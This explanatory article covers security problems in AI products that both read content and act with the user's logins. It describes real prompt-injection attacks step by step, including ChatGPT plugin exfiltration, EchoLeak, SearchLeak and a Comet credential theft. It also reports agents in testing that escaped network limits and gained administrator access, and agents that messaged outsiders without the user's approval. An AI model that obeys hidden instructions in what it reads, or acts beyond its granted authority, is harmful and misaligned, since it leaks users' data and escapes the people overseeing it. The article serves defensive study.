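# Security problems of combining AI assistants that read with AI agents that act

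## How reading assistants and acting agents came to share one system

Products built on large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and similar services, do two kinds of work. A reading assistant summarises, searches or answers questions about content and takes no other action. An acting agent carries out tasks by calling tools that let it click, send messages, buy things or log in. Since 2025 the large AI companies have been putting both functions into one product. Such a combined system uses one model, or several models sharing one working text, both to read outside content and to act for the user.

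This raises a security problem because the system holds the user's logins, and much of what it reads is untrusted content, meaning text or images that someone other than the user or the developer could have written. Many security researchers call this a structural fault, meaning a weakness that comes from how the components connect and remains even when each one works as designed. Vendors tend to describe it as a risk they can reduce over time. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI expects to keep working on the problem for years and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it.

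### Context, tools and the agent cycle

A language model takes in a sequence of text, sometimes with images, and generates a continuation. This sequence, called the context, holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and anything the product has fetched, such as a web page, an email or a screenshot. Developers label these parts and train models to give priority to the developer and the user. But the labels are just more text in the sequence, and the priority is a learned tendency, so nothing in the model guarantees that it will treat text from a web page as material to report on and text from the user as a request to carry out.

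On its own, a model can only produce output for someone to read. To let it act, a developer lists tools in the context, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. One tool might open a web address and another might send an email. A tool call is structured text in which the model names a tool and fills in the inputs. An ordinary program around the model recognises the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the context. That program normally has the network connection and access to the user's accounts. It can check that a call is well formed, but it cannot determine from the call alone which part of the context led the model to produce it.

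An agent repeats this exchange in a cycle. The model reads the context and picks a step, the program carries it out, and the outcome (such as a new page or an error message) goes into the context for the next round. OpenAI said its early Computer-Using Agent clicks, scrolls or types until it judges the task complete or needs the user, and asks for confirmation before sensitive steps such as entering login details. The context grows with every round, so after a dozen web pages it may contain one sentence from the user and thousands of words by other people, any of which can influence a later step.

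### Two requests to the same product

A user of a browser with a built-in AI opens a travel blog and types "summarise this page". The product copies the page's text into the context, and some products add a screenshot or material from other open tabs. The task needs no credentials of its own, but the browser loads pages with the user's logins, so the same request on a bank statement puts the statement into the context. Little data has to leave the system apart from the copy sent to the AI company's servers. However, a summary can still open an outbound channel, which is any way for data to get out. If the answer displays an image from another server, the browser must send that server a request, which can carry data.

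When the user types "book this flight", the agent reads the airline's site and perhaps a price comparison, then checks the calendar for the dates and the inbox for a frequent-flyer number. What it reads comes from the airline, advertisers, reviewers and anyone who has emailed the user. The agent works in the user's logged-in airline account and pays with a saved card. It must send the airline the passenger's name, travel dates and card details to get a ticket, so a rule against sending any data out would make the booking impossible.

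Both requests may go to the same model with the same tools. Unless the product removes those tools for the summary, the model can send an email or submit a form while writing it, though the user asked for neither. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that OpenAI released in October 2025 and closed in August 2026, put its acting functions in a separate agent mode. OpenAI said the agent viewed pages, clicked and typed "just as you would". The company advised people to run it logged out when a task did not require their accounts, and designed it to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email. For the flight, staying logged out protects the user during the search, but the user often has to log in at checkout.

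### Instructions hidden in content

In an indirect prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never types into the chat.

In a harmless example, the owner of a recipe site might add a line of white text on a white background, invisible to human visitors, asking any AI that processes the page to answer in rhyme. A user who asks for a summary of the recipe then gets it in verse. The hidden line entered the AI's context along with the list of ingredients, without anyone breaking into the browser or the site. Some job applicants have used the same trick, hiding white text in their CVs to get better marks from screening software.

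An assistant that only reads usually does harm by giving a bad answer, which can be serious if someone relies on it. Giving it tools increases the harm it can do. In a hypothetical case from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to summarise unread emails, one of which contains hidden instructions, and the agent forwards the user's tax documents to the attacker. Computer scientists call this kind of agent a confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

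OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) analyses prompt injection attacks with two terms from older security engineering. A source is a way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, and a system that combines reading with acting has both. A summariser without tools has many sources but few sinks, while a script that books a fixed flight without reading outside text has a sink but hardly any sources.

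Hidden instructions are hard to filter out before the model reads them. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, more than blunt commands. Detecting these attacks is close to detecting a lie, often without the facts that would expose it.

### What browsers already keep apart

Web browsers had an earlier form of this problem. They run code written by strangers in the same program that people use for banking. Their main protection is to keep pages separate unless they have the same origin, meaning the same scheme (http or https), host name (such as bank.com) and port number.

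The separation matters because of cookies. A cookie is a small piece of data that a site gives to the browser, which sends it back with later requests to that site. After a customer logs in to a bank's site, the bank uses a cookie to recognize them. Someone who obtains that cookie can often act as the customer without the password. When OpenAI closed Atlas, it therefore told users in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* not to share exported cookie files with anyone they did not trust.

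Suppose the user has logged in to the bank in one tab and opens an unrelated page in another. Code on the unrelated page cannot read the balance or the bank's cookies because of the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops code from one origin reading or changing the data of another. The rule also applies within a single window, where a page can embed another page in a frame, called an iframe. Many sites use iframes to show maps, videos and advertisements. If the unrelated page embeds the bank's page, the user may see both. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) explains that neither frame can read the other unless the sites explicitly allow it. Many sensitive sites also block other sites from embedding them at all.

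The policy restricts code in web pages but not the user, who can copy the balance and paste it into a comment box on the other site. An agent that sees the whole window and operates the mouse and keyboard has the same freedom. Text from both frames can enter its context, and it can type what it read in one into a form in the other. Browser designers could leave the user unrestricted because people seldom mistake a stranger's sentence on a web page for their own intention, but they had no such assurance about a language model when they gave it the same freedom.

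Products differ in how much of that freedom they give an agent. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, computer scientists at the University of Washington, compared seven agentic browsers in early 2026. The most restrictive gave the model limited information about a page in a fixed format, while most of the least restrictive appeared to let the model use the browser as a person does.

### From separate tools to agentic browsers

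The simplest products are page summarisers, which read the open page and answer questions about it. Email and office assistants read messages, files and calendars, and many can also draft and send email. An inbox is a particular risk because anyone who knows the address can put text there without the user visiting a website. An agentic browser is a web browser with a built-in AI that can read pages and act on them. Personal agents work across many accounts, often on the vendor's computers and for long periods without supervision. These types overlap, and a vendor can turn one into another by adding tools.

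OpenAI released its research assistant and its acting agent separately before merging them. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* presented an agent with its own browser that could look at a web page and type, click and scroll. Deep Research gathered information and wrote reports. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*, Operator could not analyse data and Deep Research could not interact with websites. In July 2025 the company combined them in ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) advertised as "bridging research and action". The new agent worked in a virtual computer that had two kinds of browser, a command line and connectors to services such as Gmail, and that kept context from one tool to the next. This was more convenient for users, but it also allowed text from an unknown website to sit in the same context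 as the contents of a mailbox, with the tools to act on either.

Three months later, Atlas brought the combination to an everyday browser. It had a sidebar for questions and summaries, and paying users could switch on the agent. When people first opened Atlas, they could import bookmarks, history and saved passwords from their previous browser, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*. Perplexity, an AI search company, already had a competing browser called Comet.

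### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025 Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, told its clients to block AI browsers. Decision Marketing's *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers ‘now’* reports that the firm defines these browsers by two features. The first is an "AI sidebar", which lets users summarise, search, translate and interact with web content through the developer's AI services. The second is an "agentic transaction capability", which lets the browser navigate websites and complete tasks on its own, especially in sessions where the user has logged in. The sidebar is in effect a reading assistant, and the transaction capability is an acting agent. Gartner counted both Comet and Atlas as AI browsers.

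Thurrott's *Gartner* quotes the analysts' advice that chief information security officers "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". The sidebar worried the analysts because it often sends the active page, browsing history and open tabs to the developer's servers. They wrote that a company could assess those servers and accept the risk, but should still warn staff that anything on view might be sent. They also imagined employees telling the browser to complete their compulsory cybersecurity training.

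Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) argued that Gartner had chosen the wrong target. An employee who pastes a confidential document into an ordinary chatbot leaks it as surely as an AI browser's sidebar does, and prompt injection threatens any agent that logs in to systems and carries out transactions, with or without a browser window. The article is right about the mechanism, which needs only a shared context and a tool, but it overlooks how much more a browser agent can reach. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, points out that people trust browsers with their bank accounts, health portals and social media, and that an agent added to the browser gets the same access. Such an agent may reach every site where the user has a live session, whereas an office agent can reach only the services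 connected to it.

### Personal agents in 2026

Later events have supported the objection. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its functions to a new ChatGPT desktop application. Search Engine Land reported that the application combines browsing with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. According to launch reports collected in Tsai's *ChatGPT Work and ChatGPT Classic* (2026), ChatGPT Work draws on information from the user's apps, runs on a schedule and can operate the computer in the background. Chrome users can add a ChatGPT extension to their browser. A company that had followed Gartner by adding Atlas to a list of forbidden programs would have had to update that list to cover these replacements.

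Personal agents have since extended the combination well beyond the browser. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) compares it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email, calendar or health information on command. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it can also open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for the user. Meta stresses that each Muse agent has its own secure virtual machine, which also holds the user's data. Such a machine can isolate one customer's agent from another's, but it does not by itself separate what the agent reads from what it can do.

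OpenAI introduced its own version, Dots, three weeks later. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across the apps a user connects and pass a separate check before they act. On 2 December the company extended them from its $100-a-month plan to the $20 one. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that they can browse, send email and make purchases, depending on the access a user grants, and names Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct as the competition. They keep working after the user closes the app, and Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026) adds that they will soon have their own email addresses. Unless OpenAI limits who may write to those addresses, strangers will be able to send text straight to the agent.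 The default for large organisations has reversed since Gartner's warning, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* states that Dots come enabled on ChatGPT Enterprise.

Since the same day, Dots have also been able to sign in to websites with saved logins. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) relays OpenAI's account of how this works. The user approves the login, and if the password comes from the password manager 1Password, the model never sees it. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. Hiding the password prevents the model from revealing it, but an attacker who injects an instruction during the session would not need the password. OpenAI acknowledges that, even with its safeguards, some risk remains that a web page's hidden instructions will succeed.

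## The argument that the combination itself is the fault

A fault is incidental if repairing the component that contains it removes it, and structural if it remains after every component has been repaired. Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, examined the code of Browser Use, a popular open-source browsing agent, and found problems that illustrate the difference. An attacker could get around the check that limits the agent to approved websites, which is an incidental fault because a programmer can correct the check. Untrusted text on a web page could also hijack the agent, and correcting the check would not prevent this because approved websites carry text from strangers too.

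### The premises

The argument that this hijacking is structural has four premises. One is that nothing inside a language model enforces a boundary between instructions and data. An operating system, by contrast, can mark an area of memory as writable or executable but not both, so data that an attacker writes there cannot run as a program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, makes this comparison and finds no equivalent in language models.

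Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside models for a boundary between text with different labels, such as "user" and "tool". They trained classifiers to detect a text's label from a model's internal activity, using identical text under every label so that the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. When they then gave models text that sounded like a user but carried the tool label, the classifiers mostly identified it as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest. The experiment explains how the tested models fail, but it does not prove that every future model will fail the same way.

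A reading assistant must also read text written by strangers, because it cannot summarise a page without reading it. Even reputable sites publish reviews, comments and advertisements from outsiders, so restricting the assistant to those sites does not remove the problem. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes the same weakness in agentic browsers and in chatbots that search the web, since both put the developer's instructions and other people's text into one context.

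An acting agent must hold some of the user's authority, as in the flight booking, so a designer can narrow that authority but not remove it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. The airline's server receives the same request from a logged-in account whether the user or a hidden instruction prompted it.

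The remaining premise is that combining reading with acting gives anyone who can put text into the shared context some chance of steering what the agent does with the user's authority. That chance is enough for the argument, even if most attacks fail. OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning. Fortune (2025) quotes its statement that agent mode in Atlas "expands the security threat surface".

### The confused deputy

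Computer scientists encountered this kind of fault decades before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics there, but the same directory held the billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing information.

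Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could refuse to write in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code had been correct until the company added the permission. Hardy concluded that the fault arose because the compiler had two sources of authority, the customer and the company, and no way to state which one it was using for a given file.

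Security researchers call such a permission ambient authority. It applies automatically to whatever a program requests, and the program never specifies which permission it is using. A browser works in much the same way when it attaches the user's cookies to every request to a bank.

Tymshare first gave the compiler a command for switching between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging file. A customer with no right to the billing records could not give the compiler a capability for them. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also called *The Confused Deputy*, show a modern version in which the program that launches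 the compiler opens the debugging file itself and passes on the open file instead of its name.

Capabilities would help a combined system, but less than they helped the compiler. The difference, according to *Silent Egress* (2026), is that the doubt in the classic case is about whom the deputy is serving, while with a language model it is about what the user intended. If the travel agent receives a capability only for one airline's booking form, hidden text in a hotel review can no longer make it open the inbox. But the text can still push the agent towards a more expensive ticket on that form, because the user authorised a purchase there and left the model to choose the fare from what it read.

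Someone also has to decide which capabilities to give an agent. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list its permissions in advance. But an agent receives its task in imprecise language and discovers what it needs as it works. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating such requests into enforceable permissions as an open research problem.

### Why the NCSC rejects the comparison with SQL injection

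In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning about the popular analogy between prompt injection and SQL injection. SQL is the language that programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of SQL into a form on a website, the site pastes it into its own query, and the database executes it. The developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text.

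David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has a similar cure. Programmers stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the values that visitors supply, so the database never treats those values as part of the command. This works because a database carries out instructions but only stores data or uses it in a query. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. In his view, training a model to favour instructions, marking data as data and scanning for attacks are all attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not make.

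David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can repair a classical confused deputy, but the developer of an AI system can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. The NCSC recommends using ordinary, predictable software to restrict what the system can do, whatever the model produces. It also repeats a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. This rule would severely restrict a combined system. Once an assistant had read an email from an unknown sender, it should have no more power over the mailbox than the sender has. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

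His account of next-token prediction shows why the model offers no guarantee, but it leaves open whether a model could learn to separate instructions from data reliably. He claims only that the problem may never be "totally mitigated". His practical worry is timing. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become central to many websites whose developers had done little about the risk, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

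### Three features that are dangerous together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, turned the argument into a test that users can apply. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A system with all three lets an attacker steal the data. His example is a single tool that provided all three, a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It let a model read the user's private code, read public bug reports, which anyone can file, and submit code changes that could expose what it had read.

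The same thing can happen with features that look harmless separately. One example, adapted from one of Meta's, is an email assistant that can read new mail, search the user's saved documents and send messages. In this example, the assistant's display loads no remote images and the user wrote all the documents. The table shows the worst that one hostile email could do to each version of the product.

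| Features in the product | Worst result of one hostile email |
|---|---|
| Reads new mail | A misleading summary |
| Searches documents | None, since the model never reads the email |
| Sends messages | None, for the same reason |
| Reads new mail and searches documents | Private details appear in a summary that only the user sees |
| Searches documents and sends messages | None, since the model never reads the email |
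| Reads new mail and sends messages | Contacts receive messages that the user did not approve |
| Has all three | The attacker receives the user's tax return |

In the full product, the hostile email enters the context and the model calls the document search. The tax return then enters the context, and the model calls the sending tool with the attacker's address. The mail server delivers a message, the search finds a document and the sending tool transmits a valid email, so a developer who inspected these tools for a defect would find none. Removing any one of them would make the theft impossible but would also remove a function that users want.

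Willison observes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the attacks of this kind that researchers reported, usually by blocking the route by which data left. These fixes, like Tymshare protecting one more file, work only until someone finds another route. A vendor also cannot make them for a combination that users assemble themselves from several companies' tools.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to other kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta proposes, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

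- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

To "change state" means to alter something, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. The trifecta concerns only data theft. An agent might be able to read customer complaints and restart a company's servers but not send anything out. It would lack the trifecta's outbound channel but have all three of Meta's properties, and a hostile complaint might cause it to shut down the company's website.

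Meta's rule covers more harms than Willison's but is more lenient about the remedy. Willison tells users to avoid the trifecta entirely, while Meta permits all three properties if a person approves the agent's actions or they pass another reliable check. For a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details, Meta suggests asking the user to confirm every reservation and payment and restricting the web addresses the agent can visit. Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through. For instance, an agent can browse the internet without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it gains access to internal systems.

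Willison praised the rule in *Prompt injection* (2025), a series on his blog, but objected to one of the permitted pairs. Meta's diagram marked the overlap between untrustworthy inputs and changing state as "safe", although an agent with only those properties can do damage. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to such systems could change only unimportant things. Meta then relabelled the overlaps "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, the version of the email assistant that reads and sends but cannot search documents already breaks the rule, because the user's email account is a sensitive system. The rule depends heavily on how a developer classifies each system. A developer who counts only confidential files as sensitive would approve a product that can impersonate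 its user.

Meta acknowledges that people may confirm a warning without reading it and that the rule is a poor fit for agents that work in the background. Meta's own Muse, launched ten months later, combines all three properties, so under the rule it needs supervision or restrictions.

### Whether the fault lies in agents generally

Agents also exceed their authority when no outside attacker is directing them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such an incident, which happened while OpenAI was training and testing agents with some safeguards disabled. The agents used a shared service for software packages to get around network restrictions, broke into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The paper concludes that an agent needs the same external limits whether an attacker, a mistake or a misaligned goal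 causes a forbidden action.

An experiment in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) supports the case against combined systems, although its results may seem to suggest that the pairing with a reading assistant is a side issue. In 100 test scenarios, an agent read an email thread in which a colleague made two requests. One was within the authority the user had delegated, and the other required contacting an outsider without the user's approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contacted the outsider in 6% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user stated in advance that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Whenever an agent contacted the outsider, it used the user's authority to act on a sentence someone else had written. None of the emails contained an attack, so the experiment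 also shows that the harm does not require malice.

However, products that seem only to read have leaked data too. Willison (2026) reports that Ayush Paul got Claude's ordinary chat assistant to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. The assistant could remember earlier conversations and fetch web pages. A hostile site got the assistant to fetch a series of addresses that together spelled out the information, and the site's server received the requests. Anthropic has since closed that route. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* notes that attackers could also hijack Deep Research.

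These cases show that the product labels are too coarse. Fetching a page sends a request, so a chat assistant that chooses which addresses to fetch is already acting, even if it can't send email. The argument should therefore cover any product that combines strangers' text with the user's authority, including those that vendors sell as readers.

Agents that misbehave unprompted still need limits of their own. Strangers' text makes the problem worse because it lets another person choose the error. An agent that goes wrong once in a thousand ordinary tasks might be acceptable for booking restaurants, but an attacker can look for an input that makes it go wrong, decide where the money goes and send that input repeatedly.

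### Whether training will cure it

A more direct challenge is to the premise that models lack a boundary. If a model learns to ignore strangers' instructions reliably enough, it hardly matters that nothing forces it to. Willison reports a commissioned evaluation in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against recent Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, which screens a coding agent's actions. An Anthropic employee said the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

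Willison was impressed but wanted more independent confirmation. Less than three weeks later he described an attack on auto mode that the security researcher Johann Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. A reader pointed out to him that the model in that attack ran code that was not what it seemed, rather than obeying hidden instructions. So even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could do what an attacker wanted.

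Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make this point with an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The email makes a factual claim rather than ordering the agent to disregard its instructions, and the right action depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose the agent cannot check the claim, and a genuine approval would look exactly like a forged one. If the agent pays in response to such an email with probability *p*, it pays a fraudster with probability *p* and refuses a legitimate claimant with probability 1 − *p*. Training can change *p*, but these two error rates always add up to one.

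This proof applies only when the two situations look identical to the agent, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say it does not show that such pairs will always exist. The agent could tell them apart by checking a digital signature or asking the department head. Both checks use evidence from outside the email, so security no longer depends only on the model's judgement of the text. The argument also counts against letting no email influence any action, because the agent would then ignore real approvals. That drawback matters for designs that give reading and acting to separate models.

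Nobody has proved that training cannot fix prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* calls the problem unsolvable in today's models, but also says that scientists do not know how much of the weakness is inherent and how much comes from current training. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes an architectural problem that a better system prompt cannot remove. It says existing defences partly reduce the risk, and warns that studies of them use different agents, attacks and measures of success.

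Whether the fault is structural therefore depends partly on what developers can guarantee about the model. If they could specify exactly which text a model will obey and verify that it does, a hijacked model would be a defective part and the fault would be incidental. They cannot do this yet. A model with a low failure rate in tests will allow fewer successful attacks, but a bank or hospital using it still has no limit on what the remaining attacks can do. The surrounding software has to set that limit, for instance by checking each action against fixed rules before it happens.

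### The comparison with human assistants

One objection accepts all four premises but disputes the conclusion that the combination is a fault. Secretaries read letters from strangers and sign for deliveries, and swindlers sometimes fool them, but few people would call the job a design fault.

OpenAI develops the comparison with a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so its computer system caps refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends placing an AI under the same controls that a human in its position would have. In making the objection this way, OpenAI concedes most of what the critics want, which is limits that hold even after someone has deceived the agent. Critics could fairly reply that a company would also have designed a job badly if it gave a new clerk full access to a customer's mailbox, bank account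 and calendar, with training as the only safeguard.

The Decoder considers the comparison with people who fall for scams misleading. People fall for scams through inattention, trust or time pressure, and education can help them, while the confusion between a user's instructions and a page's text is built into language models. The essay on Schneier's blog adds that a fast-food worker asked for a cheeseburger and the contents of the cash drawer will not hand over the money, because people know what their job normally involves, judge who is asking and stop when something feels wrong.

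The human advantage is less clear for routine approvals. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a session in which one permission request was for a plainly dangerous command. According to Willison, only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such actions. The test measured how well people notice one bad request among many, so it is weak evidence of how well they resist a con artist. But it weakens any claim that people are always the safer choice, and it casts doubt on human approval as Meta's safeguard for agents with all three properties.

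People and AI assistants also differ in ways unrelated to gullibility. Willison says he would let a trusted friend use his logged-in browser because the friend would face social consequences for abusing that trust, whereas nobody can hold an AI system accountable. Copies of a model also tend to share its weaknesses. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model rewrite emails until an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a message without permission, which worked in 96.7% of cases. The best of those emails, unchanged, also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. An attacker can send one tested message to everyone who uses the same assistant, while a swindler has to win over each human secretary separately.

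## Attacks reported on products that read and act

In 2023 OpenAI let ChatGPT use plugins, add-ons from other companies that could fetch a web page, search for flights or read a user's email. Security researcher Johann Rehberger found that text on a web page could make ChatGPT start a second plugin the user had not asked for. *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how ChatGPT opened a website and then began a flight search through Expedia's plugin. A journalist got the same result with a doctored copy of an article from his own site, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*. ChatGPT summarised the article correctly, then started looking for flights from Seattle to Hawaii.

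In May 2023 Rehberger demonstrated an attack more harmful than an unwanted flight search. It stole data from a user's Gmail, which ChatGPT could read through a plugin from the automation company Zapier. ChatGPT fetched the attacker's page through another plugin, WebPilot, then retrieved the user's latest email through Zapier and summarised it. It then had WebPilot open a web address that contained the summary, so the attacker's server received the text as part of an ordinary page request. The attack used the user's own access to the mailbox and sent the data out through the same plugin that had read the attacker's page. Willison (2023) called it the first working proof of concept he had seen for stealing private data through ChatGPT plugins.

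Zapier responded quickly by requiring an authenticated confirmation from the user. Rehberger thought the authentication mattered because a hijacked ChatGPT could have clicked an ordinary confirmation link in the chat. OpenAI published guidance on user confirmation for plugin developers. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* describes the guidance as welcome but criticizes OpenAI for continuing to add vulnerable plugins to its store. OpenAI removed a plugin called Chat with Code after Rehberger demonstrated an attack on it.

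Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* points out that tools that only read are vulnerable too, so confirming actions is not enough. In cross-site request forgery, an older web attack, a hostile page can trigger an action on another site where the visitor is logged in, but the same-origin policy normally stops the page from reading the reply. ChatGPT, however, could read the reply and pass it on.

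### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of a security company, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. The group's own account is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Copilot answered employees' questions from their email, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. It had looked like a safer product because only people inside the organisation could use it and, according to *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), it could not send email on its own.

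The email had no effect until the employee later asked Copilot a question. Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the attacker's email and internal documents into its context. Instructions in the email led the model to select sensitive information from the context and write it into the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, the request sent the information outside the organization.

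Microsoft had three defences on this route. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, a filter removed external links from answers, and a browser policy allowed images only from approved servers. The classifier did not flag the email, and the filter missed the link. The browser enforced its policy, but the approved servers included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web content on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

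Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link, though they did have to use Copilot. The attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any documents it had retrieved for the question. That is less than the whole mailbox, but the instructions could ask the model to choose the most sensitive item. Aim Labs knew of no setting that a customer's administrator could have used to prevent the attack.

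Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and disclosed it on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it. EchoLeak, which Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, targeted a real product but has no known victim.

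Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft reportedly also added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. This addresses the cause more directly than closing the route through Teams, but Copilot's answers then leave out relevant email. Willison (2025) recognised EchoLeak as a variant of an attack that researchers had already demonstrated on a dozen products.

### The same route a year later

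In June 2026 Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another theft from Copilot, through its enterprise search. The attacker's text arrived in a link to Microsoft's website. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot treated the search terms as instructions and searched the mailbox with the employee's permissions. It put the title of an email into the address of an image, and the browser requested that image before Copilot's safeguard had made the answer harmless. The request went to Bing, an approved server, which then requested the address from the attacker's server and so revealed the title. An email title can be valuable because some services put one-time login codes there.

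Microsoft rated the flaw critical, according to The Next Web, and patched it. Varonis describes two of the three weaknesses as classic web bugs and only the treatment of search terms as specific to AI. This gives some support to the view that these attacks are a series of ordinary defects. A careful programmer could have found the fault in the image safeguard, and Microsoft could remove that whole category of fault by never loading an image from an address the model has written.

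But both attacks worked because a model with access to the employee's data read an outsider's text and wrote an answer that the browser acted on. Microsoft had fixed the route through Teams without changing this arrangement, and a second approved server turned out to have the same weakness as the first. An assistant that only answers questions can work without loading remote images, but a browser agent has to open web addresses.

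### A page summary in Comet

Brave, whose browser competes with Perplexity's Comet, was developing its own agent when it examined Comet in July 2025. In *Agentic Browser Security*, published for Brave that August, Chaikin and Sahib found that Comet passed part of a web page to its model without separating it from the user's request.

In one demonstration, a user opened a Reddit post and clicked a button to have the AI assistant summarize it. One comment contained instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag. Following them, the assistant opened the user's Perplexity account page and read their email address. It then began a new login with that address, which caused Perplexity to email a one-time password. The user was already logged in to Gmail, so the assistant could open the message and read the password. It then posted the address and password as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker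 could collect them and take over the Perplexity account.

The user did nothing after clicking the button. The assistant used the user's access to Perplexity and Gmail, and sent data out through the comment form of a well-known website. A list of approved servers would probably have included all three sites. The same-origin policy did not help either, because the assistant moved between the sites as a user would. Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs access to someone's email to summarise a Reddit discussion.

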